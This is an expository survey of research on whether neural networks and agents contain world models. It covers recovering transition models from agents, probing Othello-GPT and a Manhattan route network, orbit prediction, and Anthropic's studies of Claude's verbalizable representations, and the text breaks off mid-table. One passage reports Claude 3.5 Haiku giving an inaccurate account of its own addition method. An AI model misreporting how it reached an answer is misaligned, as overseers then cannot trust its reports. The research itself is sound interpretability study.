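However, these agents were model-based. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its training and planned with them, and the recovery method used only the resulting choices. The experiment therefore shows that an outsider can recover a model that an agent uses, but it does not test whether a model-free agent contains one.

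### Working backwards from values

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, including Jonathan Richens, tested model-free agents in *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026). Their method uses the values an agent has learned, so it needs more than the agent's behaviour.

Many model-free agents store a number Q for each action in each state, which estimates the total future reward after taking that action, with later rewards counting for less. An agent with several goals has separate values for each goal g. Accurate values satisfy the *Bellman equation*:

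Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [ r(s′, g) + γV(s′, g) ]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. The term in brackets is what arriving in s′ is worth, which is the reward r there plus the discounted value V of continuing.

Ordinary training adjusts Q to fit the environment. *P-learning*, which Letcher and colleagues introduce, instead keeps Q fixed and adjusts a candidate transition model until the two sides of the equation match as closely as possible.

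For example, suppose going left takes an agent to room 1 with probability p and otherwise outside the building. For one of its goals, arriving in room 1 is worth 10 and arriving outside is worth 5. If the agent values going left at 8.5, then 10p + 5(1 − p) = 8.5, so p is 0.7.

One goal isn't always enough. If arriving in room 3 is also worth 10, we can't tell from the value of 8.5 whether going left leads to room 1 or room 3. A second goal that is closer to one room than the other can distinguish the two possibilities. Letcher and colleagues prove that in a finite environment with randomness, as many goals as there are states will almost always determine a unique transition model. In a finite environment without randomness, almost any single reward function is enough, as long as it gives different states different worth.

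Agents trained in Reacher, a simulation of a two-jointed arm, had only four goals, each of which was to bring the fingertip close to a particular point. The values they learned were inaccurate, with a normalised squared error of 0.57 relative to the true values. Yet the transition model that P-learning extracted from those learned values had an error of only 0.00012.

Away from the four targets, the reward is zero, so the equation only requires the value of an action to be a fixed fraction of the value of the next state. Values that are all 20% too low meet this requirement as well as correct values do. An agent's values can therefore be wrong overall but still change by the right ratio from one state to the next.

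Letcher and colleagues then trained new policies entirely inside the extracted model. One had to reach a point twice as far out as any training goal, another had to put the joints at particular angles, and a third had to make them turn at particular speeds. In the real simulation, all three did almost as well as the best possible policy, even though the original agents had never been given a goal that involved speed. The values contained enough information for these new tasks, but the original agents had no way to use it for them.

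In Reacher, across different network sizes, P-learning extracted more accurate models from agents that performed better, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between performance and model error. This suggests that the structure comes from the agent, even though P-learning trains its own model and knows the reward function. If P-learning supplied the structure, the agent's quality should matter much less.

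The evidence from MountainCar, in which a car has to rock its way out of a valley, is more ambiguous. Letcher and colleagues trained one agent on goals about position and another on goals about velocity. The models extracted from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. Letcher and colleagues infer that agents with very different goals can contain similar models. But the two models also share most of their errors, some of which could come from the extraction method.

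### Cause and effect

A transition model can be accurate and still leave out what causes what. Suppose a bell rings at the moment the left door unlocks. An agent can predict both events perfectly without knowing whether the bell triggers the lock or the lock triggers the bell. As long as the building stays the same, knowing this wouldn't help the agent pursue any goal in it. But if the builders disconnect the bell, the agent needs to know which triggers which to predict whether the door will still unlock.

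In 2024, Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. Richens and colleagues compare this result with their own theorem and conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. A transition model still contains some causal information, because it gives the effects of the agent's actions on the next state. Richens and colleagues leave open how much causal knowledge their theorem requires.

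### Agents that can't see where they are

Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent sees everything and never acts at random. Cifuentes (2026) removes both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

For agents that sometimes act at random, the failure rate must be below one half. An agent that tosses a coin between "at most k" and "more than k" always succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent, and its choices contain no information about the door.

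The result for partly hidden environments holds even if every room looks the same and the agent can never tell where it is. Cifuentes explains that the agent doesn't need to know, because if it wanders at random for long enough, it will come back to the hall and try the left door as many times as the goal requires. It needs knowledge only for its first decision, when it commits to an alternative. Such an agent would have a transition model that an outsider could recover, but no useful state representation. It could achieve its goal without being able to detect that it had.

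The proof works because the goals refer to the actual rooms. If they referred only to what the agent observes, and every room looked the same, the agent could achieve them perfectly without learning anything about the doors. Cifuentes's theorem therefore doesn't show that an agent with poor senses must learn the hidden structure of its surroundings to achieve goals defined by its own observations. The proof could also fail if there were a time limit, since random wandering would no longer be good enough.

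### Knowing only parts of the world

The theorem requires competence on every goal up to a given depth, which is hard to achieve when the goals are long. An agent that gets permanently lost on 1% of its trips back to the hall completes 50 trips 61% of the time, but 1,000 trips only about once in 23,000 attempts. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. If an agent is imperfect and chooses based only on its goal and the present state, then no upper bound below 1 on its failure rate holds at every goal depth. Such an agent can't provide the unlimited accuracy that Theorem 1 seems to guarantee for very long goals.

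Lu and colleagues instead test one transition at a time. They ask the agent either-or questions about the transition and certify it if the answers fit the true probability. For a certified transition, their limit on the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. In one comparison at a depth of 100, their limit was 0.67 percentage points, while the earlier theorem's was 5.31.

But the outsider can certify a transition only if they already have its true probability or a good estimate of it. The method therefore works for auditing an agent in a known environment, such as a simulator, but can't replace exploring an unknown one.

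Lu and colleagues tested certification on a maze with 625 cells. The agent took nearly the best route to a key and a door placed at certified transitions, but it wandered and often got stuck in loops when the targets were a pen and some paper at transitions that had failed certification. An agent can therefore do very well at some tasks while its model of the rest of the maze is wrong.

They also prove that an outsider who watches an agent fail can always construct a false world in which the same behaviour looks competent. After the builders swapped the doors to rooms 5 and 6, the trained agent kept going left to look for room 5. An outsider who assumed the agent was competent would conclude that room 5 was still on the left.

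Whether this counts as an error depends on what the outsider wants to know. Richens and colleagues point out that their method can also recover an agent's own model, true or false, if the agent acts almost optimally according to that model. Suppose someone repairs the faulty door overnight and the agent's choice still flips at 35 openings. The outsider again gets 0.70, which still matches the agent's model of the door but no longer matches the door itself. The outsider can't tell from the choices alone whether the method has recovered a fact about the door or only the agent's model of it.

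### Recovered by an outsider, unused by the agent

Richens and colleagues are clear that their theorem proves that a policy contains a world model, not that the agent plans with it or has any deeper knowledge of its environment. An agent could pass the test at the faulty door with a table of memorised first moves, one for each k. The outsider would find the flip at 35 and recover the probability of 0.70, but no part of the agent would represent it or use it for anything else.

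The theorem is therefore strong evidence that structure is present, but weak evidence about how the agent uses it. Showing whether one stored probability produces all the answers would require an experiment like those that test for Davies's causal systematicity. As with the card about odd and even rooms, the outsider can pass the recovered probabilities on to a newcomer, but the agent still can't state them.

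Richens and colleagues argue that their result leaves no "model-free path" to general agents. It does rule out an agent that meets their standard without learning the transition probabilities. But Brooks was arguing against explicit representations, and the theorem allows for an agent that has no separate model to consult.

The theorem also doesn't cover every way of being competent. Its goal requires the agent to commit with its first move, before it can try the door. This prevents the agent from using Brooks's approach, which relies on checking the world when information is needed. If the agent could try the door 20 times before committing, it could choose well without having learned anything about that door beforehand. Richens and colleagues suggest that animals may have needed to succeed without repeated attempts when failure could kill them, and in such cases an animal can't use the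 world itself as a model.

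## Finding a world model in a network's activations

Researchers with access to a network's activations can look there for a representation of the state of the world. Without that access, they have to recover an agent's model by setting it many carefully chosen goals and watching what it does. Much of the debate about looking in the activations concerns two small networks, one trained on moves from a board game and the other on taxi routes.

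### How a linear probe works

Othello is a game for two players on a board of 64 squares. A player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Othello-GPT is a small language model that takes the moves played so far as input and scores each possible next move. Its input never includes the board. After each move, every layer produces 512 activations, and a researcher may want to know whether the contents of a particular square can be worked out from them.

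A *linear probe* for that square has three lists of 512 weights, one each for "black", "white" and "empty". For each list, it multiplies every activation by the matching weight and adds up the products to get a score. A standard formula then turns the three scores into probabilities.

Suppose a layer had only two activations, 0.8 and −0.3, and the square could only be black or white. If the probe's weights are 2 and 1 for black, and −2 and −1 for white, then black scores 2 × 0.8 + 1 × (−0.3) = 1.3 and white scores −1.3. The formula divides e^1.3 by e^1.3 + e^−1.3 and gives black a probability of 93%. If the disc is white, training keeps the network's weights fixed and changes the probe's weights slightly so that white would score higher next time.

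After training the probe on many examples, the researcher tests it on games left out of the training. *MetaOthello* (2026), a study of such networks, uses 64 probes, one per square, and reserves a fifth of its 100,000 games for testing them.

A *nonlinear probe* is a small neural network with an extra layer between the activations and the scores, so it can compute combinations that a weighted sum cannot.

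### Is the model in the network or in the probe?

The moves of an Othello game determine the whole board. If the activations merely preserve the moves, a powerful enough probe could learn the rules of Othello and work out the board itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) raised this problem for language models in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, pointing out that a flexible probe with enough examples can learn any task as long as the activations preserve the input.

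Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. They also built a *control task*, in which they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that it kept in all contexts, so "dog" might count as a preposition everywhere. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe that gets them right must have memorised them. They defined *selectivity* as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

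| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe is only 0.1 points better than the linear one on real grammar, and it can memorise almost any labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is poor evidence about ELMo. On another task, finding the word that each word in a sentence depends on, the large probe did slightly better with random rules than with real grammar.

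Selectivity has problems too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels comes from the probe alone. Its probing method scored 74.5% on random parts of speech, only 19.8 points below its score on the real ones. That gap made it the least selective method in the comparison, but other tests indicated the opposite. Hewitt and Liang also found that the same linear probe was more selective on ELMo's second layer than on its first, and they suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word the probe is reading. If so, accuracy on random labels depends partly on the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats low selectivity as a sign that we can't tell what the probe has exploited, not that the structure is absent.

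The random labels also have to preserve the shortcut that researchers want to rule out. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether activations from a model's written reasoning will produce a correct answer when researchers copy them into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only their position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

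### A definition that excludes trivial cases

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, turned the logic of probing into a definition. Their example is a network that steers a robot vacuum cleaner. The world w is the living room, and a camera turns it into an input α(w). The first part of the network, f₁, turns the input into activations. The network contains a world model if a simple function g of those activations gives the robot's position on a floor plan:

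g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

The function φ maps the real room to the position on the plan. Both g and φ have to be simple, because otherwise almost anything would qualify. In practice g is usually a linear probe, and the two sides only have to match approximately. The definition covers state representations but not transition models, which remain for later work.

It also has conditions to exclude cases that meet the equation for uninteresting reasons. A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function gets it directly from the input. In the six-room building, this depends on how the trained agent receives its goal. If the goal arrives as a single number from 1 to 6, no weighted sum shows whether it is odd, so if the side of the building is linearly readable from a layer, the network must have computed it. If the goal instead arrives as a row of six digits, with a 1 in the destination's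 place and 0s elsewhere, adding the digits in places 1, 3 and 5 gives the side. A successful probe on a later layer then doesn't show that the world model was learned.

Claims about language models have the same problem. Researchers have found linear maps of the world's places in the models' activations, but counts of which words occur together already contain rough linear information about geography. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg say it would take more work to show that the models learned these maps.

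A world model is *emergent* only if no equally simple function can compute it from the output. The trained agent doesn't meet this condition in the hall because its output, "left" or "right", is already the side of the building.

Finally, a world model is *causal* if it determines some aspect of what the network does. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI examined a network trained to continue Amazon reviews letter by letter, and found a single activation that tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote negative reviews when they fixed this activation at 0 and positive ones when they fixed it at 1. The activation isn't *causally complete*, because it doesn't determine the next letter. A model can also be *local*, meaning it works only in some situations. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that local models are the most anyone will find in general-purpose systems.

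### Editing the board inside Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) introduced Othello-GPT in *Emergent World Representations*. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on games from a collection of about 140,000 championship games. The first chose an illegal move 0.01% of the time and the second 5.17%, compared with 93.29% before training.

To test whether the network had memorised games, the researchers trained a copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the copy still chose illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

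They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time, not much better than 26.7% on an untrained network. The best nonlinear probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time, compared with about 25% on an untrained network. If the nonlinear probes had computed the board entirely by themselves, they should have done better on the untrained network, which also preserves some information about the moves. But that information may be harder to use in the untrained network, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a nonlinear probe may have computed the board itself.

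Interventions give stronger evidence. Li, Hopkins and colleagues took an unfinished game and chose one disc to flip, say from white to black. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output changed to the new colour, then repeated this at each later layer, because later layers also receive information from before the edit. If the network uses the board state that the probe decodes, it should predict the moves that are legal on the edited board.

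To score this, they counted the legal moves on the edited board, took that many of the network's top-ranked moves, and counted each illegal move included and each legal move missed as an error. The network averaged 2.68 errors per board without the edit and 0.12 with it. They repeated the test on 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, where the network can't have memorised how to continue, and the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

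### "Black or white" and "mine or yours"

Li, Hopkins and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board in an essentially nonlinear way. A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) probed the same network but labelled pieces relative to the current player, as "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". A linear probe then got 99.6% of squares right, compared with at most 75% under the old labels.

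The labels matter so much because converting "current player's or opponent's" into "black or white" requires multiplication. Each disc can be represented as +1 if it belongs to the current player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. The current player can be represented as +1 if black and −1 if white. Multiplying the two numbers gives +1 for every black disc and −1 for every white one. A linear probe can only add weighted activations, so it can't multiply these two numbers, even if both are easy to read. A nonlinear probe can approximate the multiplication.

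*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeated the comparison with stricter baselines. It concludes that the placement of discs alone explains the linear probe's 74.5% accuracy when discs were labeled black or white. When they were labeled as the current player's or the opponent's, the linear probe reached 98.6% and matched the nonlinear one.

The network was the same in 2022 and 2023, but its representation of the board seemed hard to read in terms of black and white, and about as explicit as activations can be in terms of mine and yours. Usable information likewise depends on both what the reader can compute and what the reader wants to know. A probe's failure therefore applies only to the set of concepts it tested. Nanda and colleagues warn researchers against projecting their preconceptions onto a network, and note that "mine" and "yours" make sense in hindsight because Othello has the same rules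 for both players.

They also ask how to describe a network that computes gravity and has an activation equal to the *square* of a distance. We could call the activation a nonlinear representation of distance, or a linear representation of squared distance, which appears in Newton's law.

The better labels also made the network easier to control. Nanda and colleagues added the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty", a fixed list of numbers, to the activations at each layer instead of adjusting them in many small steps. Flipping a disc this way left 0.10 errors per board and erasing one left 0.02, compared with about 2.7 without an edit. They also found a direction for discs that had just changed colour, which the network had not been explicitly trained to track.

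Part of this board would still not count as learned under the definition. Whether a square is empty depends only on whether its move has appeared in the list, and a linear function of the input can detect that. But a disc's colour can change many times after a player puts it down.

### Rules of thumb in the endgame

A network can also do well by relying on regularities that have little to do with the structure its trainers wanted it to learn. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes an image classifier that was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because doctors' photographs of malignant lesions often included one. Another network learned to play the video game Breakout but failed when researchers moved the paddle by a few pixels.

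Othello-GPT seems to have some rules of thumb as well as a representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues found the earliest layer at which a probe could read the whole board, and the earliest at which the network ranked all the legal moves correctly. If the network always worked out the moves from the board, the board would be readable at an earlier layer than the correct moves. But from about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the board, and this happened more often towards the end. It still happened when the researchers required only 90% of the board to be right, or only the discs that make the legal moves legal.

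Late in a game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a rule that combines "this square is empty" with a fact or two about its neighbours might be enough, without a complete board. But editing the network's internal board still changed its moves in the second half of the game, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network evidently still used the board there, perhaps to correct a first guess. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg describe such a case as a world model that only partly explains what the network does.

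The word "heuristics" can refer to rules that use a world model or to rules that work without one. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network as first updating its representation of the board and then using it to predict legal moves. The second step could consist of hundreds of local rules, each for one pattern of discs that makes one square legal. These rules would be compatible with a world model, because they would all use the same representation of the board. But if each rule worked directly from the list of moves, nothing would make their answers fit together. To find out which kind of rules a network has, we have to test whether its answers are consistent with a single world.

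### Two tests for a coherent map

Checking one move at a time is a bad test of consistency. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs. A program that always gives every column the same probability has no information about the board, but its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full.

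In the original six-room building, "forward" is a legal move from both room 1 and room 3. To tell the two rooms apart, we have to look two steps ahead, because "forward, forward" is possible only from room 1. Vafa and colleagues built two tests on this idea. In the *distinction* test, two routes lead to different places, and the model should accept continuations that are possible from one place and reject them from the other. In the *compression* test, two different routes lead to the same place, and the model should accept the same continuations after both. (The building needs exits back to the hall for this test, so that a walk round the left side and a walk round the right side can end in the same place.)

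Their main case was Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained networks on three kinds of route: shortest paths between real pick-up and drop-off points, shortest paths between such points with the distances randomly altered, and random walks across the same map.

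All the networks looked excellent at first. When asked for a route, they gave a valid one at least 96% of the time, and 97% of the routes from the network trained on shortest paths really were the shortest. Linear probes could usually tell which intersection the taxi had reached. The new tests gave very different results:

| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction | Valid routes with 10% detours |
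|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Altered shortest paths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

The compression score is the share of cases in which the network treated two routes to the same place alike. The distinction score is the share the network got right of the continuations that distinguish one place from another.

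For the last column, Vafa and colleagues replaced each turn the network chose with a random legal turn 10% of the time. The network trained on shortest paths gave valid routes 99% of the time without detours, 69% with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, and 0% with a 50% chance. The decline is steep, but the drop at 1% is milder than the "collapse" in popular accounts, which also describe the detours as blocked streets rather than random turns. The network trained on random walks gave valid routes 74% of the time even when three-quarters of its turns were random.

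Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the street map that the random-walk network's routes implied. Their map included streets that pointed in impossible directions and passed over one another. Routes from the true map with errors added at the same rate produced a much better drawing, so copying errors can't easily explain these flaws.

The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games passed both tests and handled forced moves almost perfectly, while the version trained on championship games failed both tests and broke down as soon as moves were forced. In both domains, random examples led to a more coherent world model than purposeful ones. A likely reason is that people with a goal visit fewer situations, as the good players in the sugar factory did.

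### A good map and a lost position

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, re-examined the network trained on random walks by looking at its activations. For each intersection, they averaged the network's activations when a taxi was there and subtracted the overall average to get a direction that represents that intersection. By comparing new activations with these directions, they could identify 99.6% of the intersections at least nine times out of ten.

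They tested whether the network used these directions by "teleporting" a taxi. They chose two intersections next to the same destination, subtracted the direction for the taxi's intersection from the network's activations, and added the direction for the other. In 93% of 200 cases, the network then chose the turn that led from the new position to the destination. It never did so without the edit, and did so in only 8% of cases with random intersections. Directions from linear probes worked at most 59% of the time, although the probes identified the position almost as well, so a direction that accurately identifies a fact may still be poor for changing it.

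The network's activations encoded the streets too. Given an intersection and a turn, a probe predicted the right next intersection for 89% of legal turns from intersections it hadn't trained on. This is evidence of a transition model, which a probe for the present position alone couldn't provide. The network also had a "compass" that tracked the direction of the destination. With the compass removed, the taxi still made legal turns but had difficulty reaching distant places.

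Beckmann and colleagues attribute the bad routes to the network losing track of the taxi's position, even though its map is good. The network represents each of 4,516 intersections as a direction in a space with far fewer dimensions, so the directions overlap. The overlap does little harm while the signal for the true position is strong, but that signal weakens when a taxi has made many turns and is still far from its goal. Training rides started a median of 9 moves from the goal, whereas the rides that Vafa and colleagues used to draw their map started a median of 32 moves away. On these unfamiliar rides, the direction for a wrong intersection can become the most active, and the network then picks a turn that is legal there but impossible at the taxi's true position.

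This also changes how to interpret the compression score. In all 146 pairs of routes that Beckmann and colleagues examined, the activations showed the same, correct intersection at the end of both routes, including 94 pairs that failed the test. When they moved the destination further away without changing the routes, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, but the intersection could still be read from the activations in 99.8% of cases. The failures came from difficulty continuing the ride, not from failing to recognise that two routes had met.

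If the diagnosis is right, strengthening the signal for the true position should improve the routes. The share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69. Compression is still well short of 1, so some of the incoherence remains.

The disagreement is partly about definitions. Vafa and colleagues judge a network by its output, and say it has recovered the world if it generates all the valid sequences and no others. By that standard, the network fails if its map is wrong or if it loses track of its position. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define a world model by what the activations contain, and by that standard the network trained on random walks does very well. Whether the fault is in the map or in the tracking hardly matters to a passenger, but an engineer needs to know which one to fix.

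Despite the reply, the networks trained on shortest paths, which broke down after a few detours, still seem to lack a coherent map. In one of them, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections, and probes found the right next intersection for 23.5% of turns.

Other recent work tries to improve the map during training. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) uses the shortest-path routes and reports better compression scores from new training methods. One of these methods slightly reduced the precision of the network's distinctions, since encouraging a network to treat different routes alike may also make it confuse places that differ. Beckmann and colleagues got the best street predictions from a network that also had to predict its own next internal state.

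In *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) prove that, under mild assumptions, networks that favour simple functions and train on several tasks recover the hidden variables that generated their data. They add that this depends on the network's architecture.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's force

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa et al., 2025) examines a harder case, a network that predicts the paths of planets. The network might have learned Newtonian mechanics, in which gravity bends each path, or it might only have learned to continue curves.

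Their method, the *inductive bias probe*, tests how a network learns new tasks rather than looking at its activations. The researchers repeatedly train the network on small artificial datasets that fit a proposed world model and examine how it extends each one to new cases. If the network has learned Newtonian mechanics, a few examples should lead it to answers consistent with the state of a Newtonian system (its masses, positions and velocities). The network predicted orbits well, but when the researchers adapted it to predict forces, it did not recover Newton's law. They concluded that it had learned rules of thumb specific to its original task.

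*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) found that a small change in training, limiting how many past positions a network sees, can alter what it learns about orbits. With a long history, the network fitted an ellipse to all the earlier points and continued the curve, consistent with Johannes Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses. With a very short history, it learned a Newtonian model and computed gravitational forces.

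We can see why from the equation for a planet's next position. If r is its position, Δt is a short interval and a is its acceleration, then

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t) Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. The last term is the bend due to gravity. It contains the planet's acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network given only the last two positions can't fit an ellipse to a long curve, so it has to compute something equivalent to this term.

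This result weakens the inference that a network that doesn't represent Newtonian force has learned only rules of thumb. An ellipse is a coherent model of an orbit, and it gives correct predictions as long as nothing disturbs the planet. But it doesn't include force, which would be needed to predict the planet's path if a second star came near. As with black and white discs, a test for one model can fail because the network has learned another.

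### A ladder of claims

"The network has a world model" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own evidence. The results below are for Othello-GPT trained on random games and for the Manhattan network trained on random walks.

| Claim | Test | Othello-GPT | Manhattan network |
|---|---|---|---|
| The structure is *decodable* | A probe does well on new examples and much worse on an untrained network or random labels | 98% of squares, against 75% on an untrained network | 99% of positions, against 10% on an untrained network |
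| It is *cheaply decodable* | A linear probe is enough, and the same kind of probe fails on the raw input | 99.6% for "mine or yours", 75% for "black or white" | A linear probe gives the same 99% |
| The network *uses* it | Editing it changes the output to fit the edited world, and random edits don't | Errors fall from 2.7 to 0.1 per board | 93% of teleported taxis take the right turn, against 8% with random intersections |
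| It is *coherent* | Different routes to the same state lead to the same continuations, and the pieces fit together in unfamiliar situations | Passes both of Vafa and colleagues' tests | Compression of only 0.50, despite a map that is mostly right |

Passing one test doesn't guarantee passing those below it in the table. For instance, a linear readout recovered the latitude and longitude of Manhattan's intersections almost perfectly from the activations, but Beckmann and colleagues say they haven't shown that the network uses these coordinates.

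A network can also use one piece of structure well without having the rest. The networks trained on shortest paths had a working compass but only a poor map of the streets. Changing the compass turned the taxi towards the chosen direction, with a typical error of about 25 degrees. Beckmann and colleagues followed one network through training on random walks, and it learned the compass and which turns were legal before it could reliably tell one intersection from another.

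## What language models can report of what they use

Othello-GPT can output only moves, so it cannot report how it keeps track of the board. A chatbot can answer questions about itself, but its answers may not match what its network does. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traces how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The network uses two parallel routes. One estimates the rough size of the sum, while the other works out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. If the sum is about 92 and ends in 5, it has to be 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

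The model gave a correct way to add but an incorrect account of how it had added. It probably learned to add and to explain addition separately. Many texts explain how to carry the 1, and a model can learn to explain addition by imitating them. Any procedure that worked was enough to get sums right, even if the network couldn't describe it. People misdescribe their own skills too, but researchers can rarely compare a person's description with the mechanism itself.

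Later experiments suggest that language models can do more than imitate human explanations. Some of the information a network uses seems to reach its reports, depending on the format in which the network holds it, so these reports may be evidence of what the network has learned.

### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) looks for information that a model holds in a *verbalizable* format, meaning the model could put it into words if the occasion arose. The experiments were mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

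Their method starts from small changes. If a researcher raises one activation in a middle layer slightly, the change passes through the later layers and alters the model's scores for possible next words, both at that point in the text and further on. Mathematicians call a table of such sensitivities a *Jacobian*. In a single text, the table mixes the model's general tendency to express a concept with whatever it is doing with that concept at the time. Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged the tables over 1,000 texts and over many positions in each. The result is the *Jacobian lens*:

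word scores = W × J × h

Here, h is the row of activations at one layer. J is the averaged table, which converts these activations into their typical effect on the network's last layer. W is the network's own table for turning its last layer into word scores. (The full formula also rescales the numbers before applying W.)

The readout consists of the highest-scoring words. Each score is a weighted sum of the activations, as in a linear probe, but the weights come from how activations affect the model's own words rather than from training on a fact that researchers chose.

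Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction, like the ones that Nanda and colleagues added to Othello-GPT's activations. There are more words than activations in a layer, so a sum of enough directions could reproduce any activations. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the *J-space* as the patterns that are weighted sums of only a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. The J-space never accounts for more than a tenth of the variation in the activations.

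The readout is mostly noise in the first third of the network, and in the last few layers it just shows the next word. In between, it can contain words that appear in neither the question nor the answer. When the model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the readout includes "spider".

The readout could still be a side effect of work the network does elsewhere. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares this possibility to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. To rule this out, the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

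### The same passage with two questions

A model might hold information in this format whenever it uses the information, or only when it needs to talk about it. To find out, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model one of two questions, followed by the same passage. One question asked for the next word, and the other asked about a property of the passage, such as when its events took place. Only the question could explain a difference in the readout as the model read the passage.

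In one passage, the next word had to be in the past tense. The model continued in the right tense, but "past" never appeared among the readout's top ten words. When the model was asked about the time of the events, "past" appeared before the model started to answer. In another passage, the next word had to be an adjective. The model supplied "unacceptable" with no sign of "adjective" in the readout. When the model was asked about the part of speech, words related to "adjective" appeared at three points in the passage, and the model answered correctly.

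An absent label could mean only that the lens missed it. A test with line lengths is more convincing because it includes an intervention. To continue a text with fixed-width lines, a language model has to track how many characters a line contains so that it can break the line in the right place. While the model did this, no numbers appeared in the readout. Replacing every number in the forties with one in the sixties didn't move the line break.

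When the researchers asked for the length of the line, numbers appeared at twenty points and the model answered "46". The same replacement changed this answer to "65". When they asked for the first letter of the number, the replacement changed the answer from "F" to "S". The results were similar across eleven passages. The network evidently used the line length in every case, but put it into the J-space only when a question required it.

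### A small part of each concept

Gurnee and colleagues then measured how much of a concept lies in the J-space. They gave the model prompts of the form "Tell me about" followed by a concept, recorded its activations just before it replied, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split the result into a J-space part, built from 16 lens directions, and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance.

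Next, they told the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. If it was about to answer "soccer", they might swap in rugby, exchanging either the J-space parts of the two concepts or the remainders. They made all the swaps equally large, so that the size of a part couldn't decide the outcome. They counted a swap as a success if the new item rose from outside the model's top ten candidate answers into the top five.

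In a second experiment, they swapped concepts that the model needed for an unspoken step, like the spider in the question about legs. They counted a swap as successful only if the answer that fitted the new concept came first.

| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item | Reasoning through an unspoken step |
|---|---|---|
| Single lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| The J-space part of each concept | 59% | 61% |
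| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The gap between 59% and 5% is partly expected, because the lens picks out directions by their effect on words. The results for reasoning are stronger evidence that the J-space matters, since the model never outputs the concept the researchers swapped. The remainder affects reasoning mostly by changing the J-space in later layers, so its effect nearly disappears when the researchers hold the J-space part fixed.

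The model can also use one lens direction to answer different questions. After the researchers swapped "France" for "China", it gave China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. Of 192 such swaps, including months, animals and numbers, 76 produced the right new answer, and 101 did so at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the J-space before the swap.

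### What works without the J-space

If a network uses some information outside the J-space, tasks that depend on that information should survive changes to the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model eight passages without naming their language. For a passage in Spanish, they swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model read the question:

| Task | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
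|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
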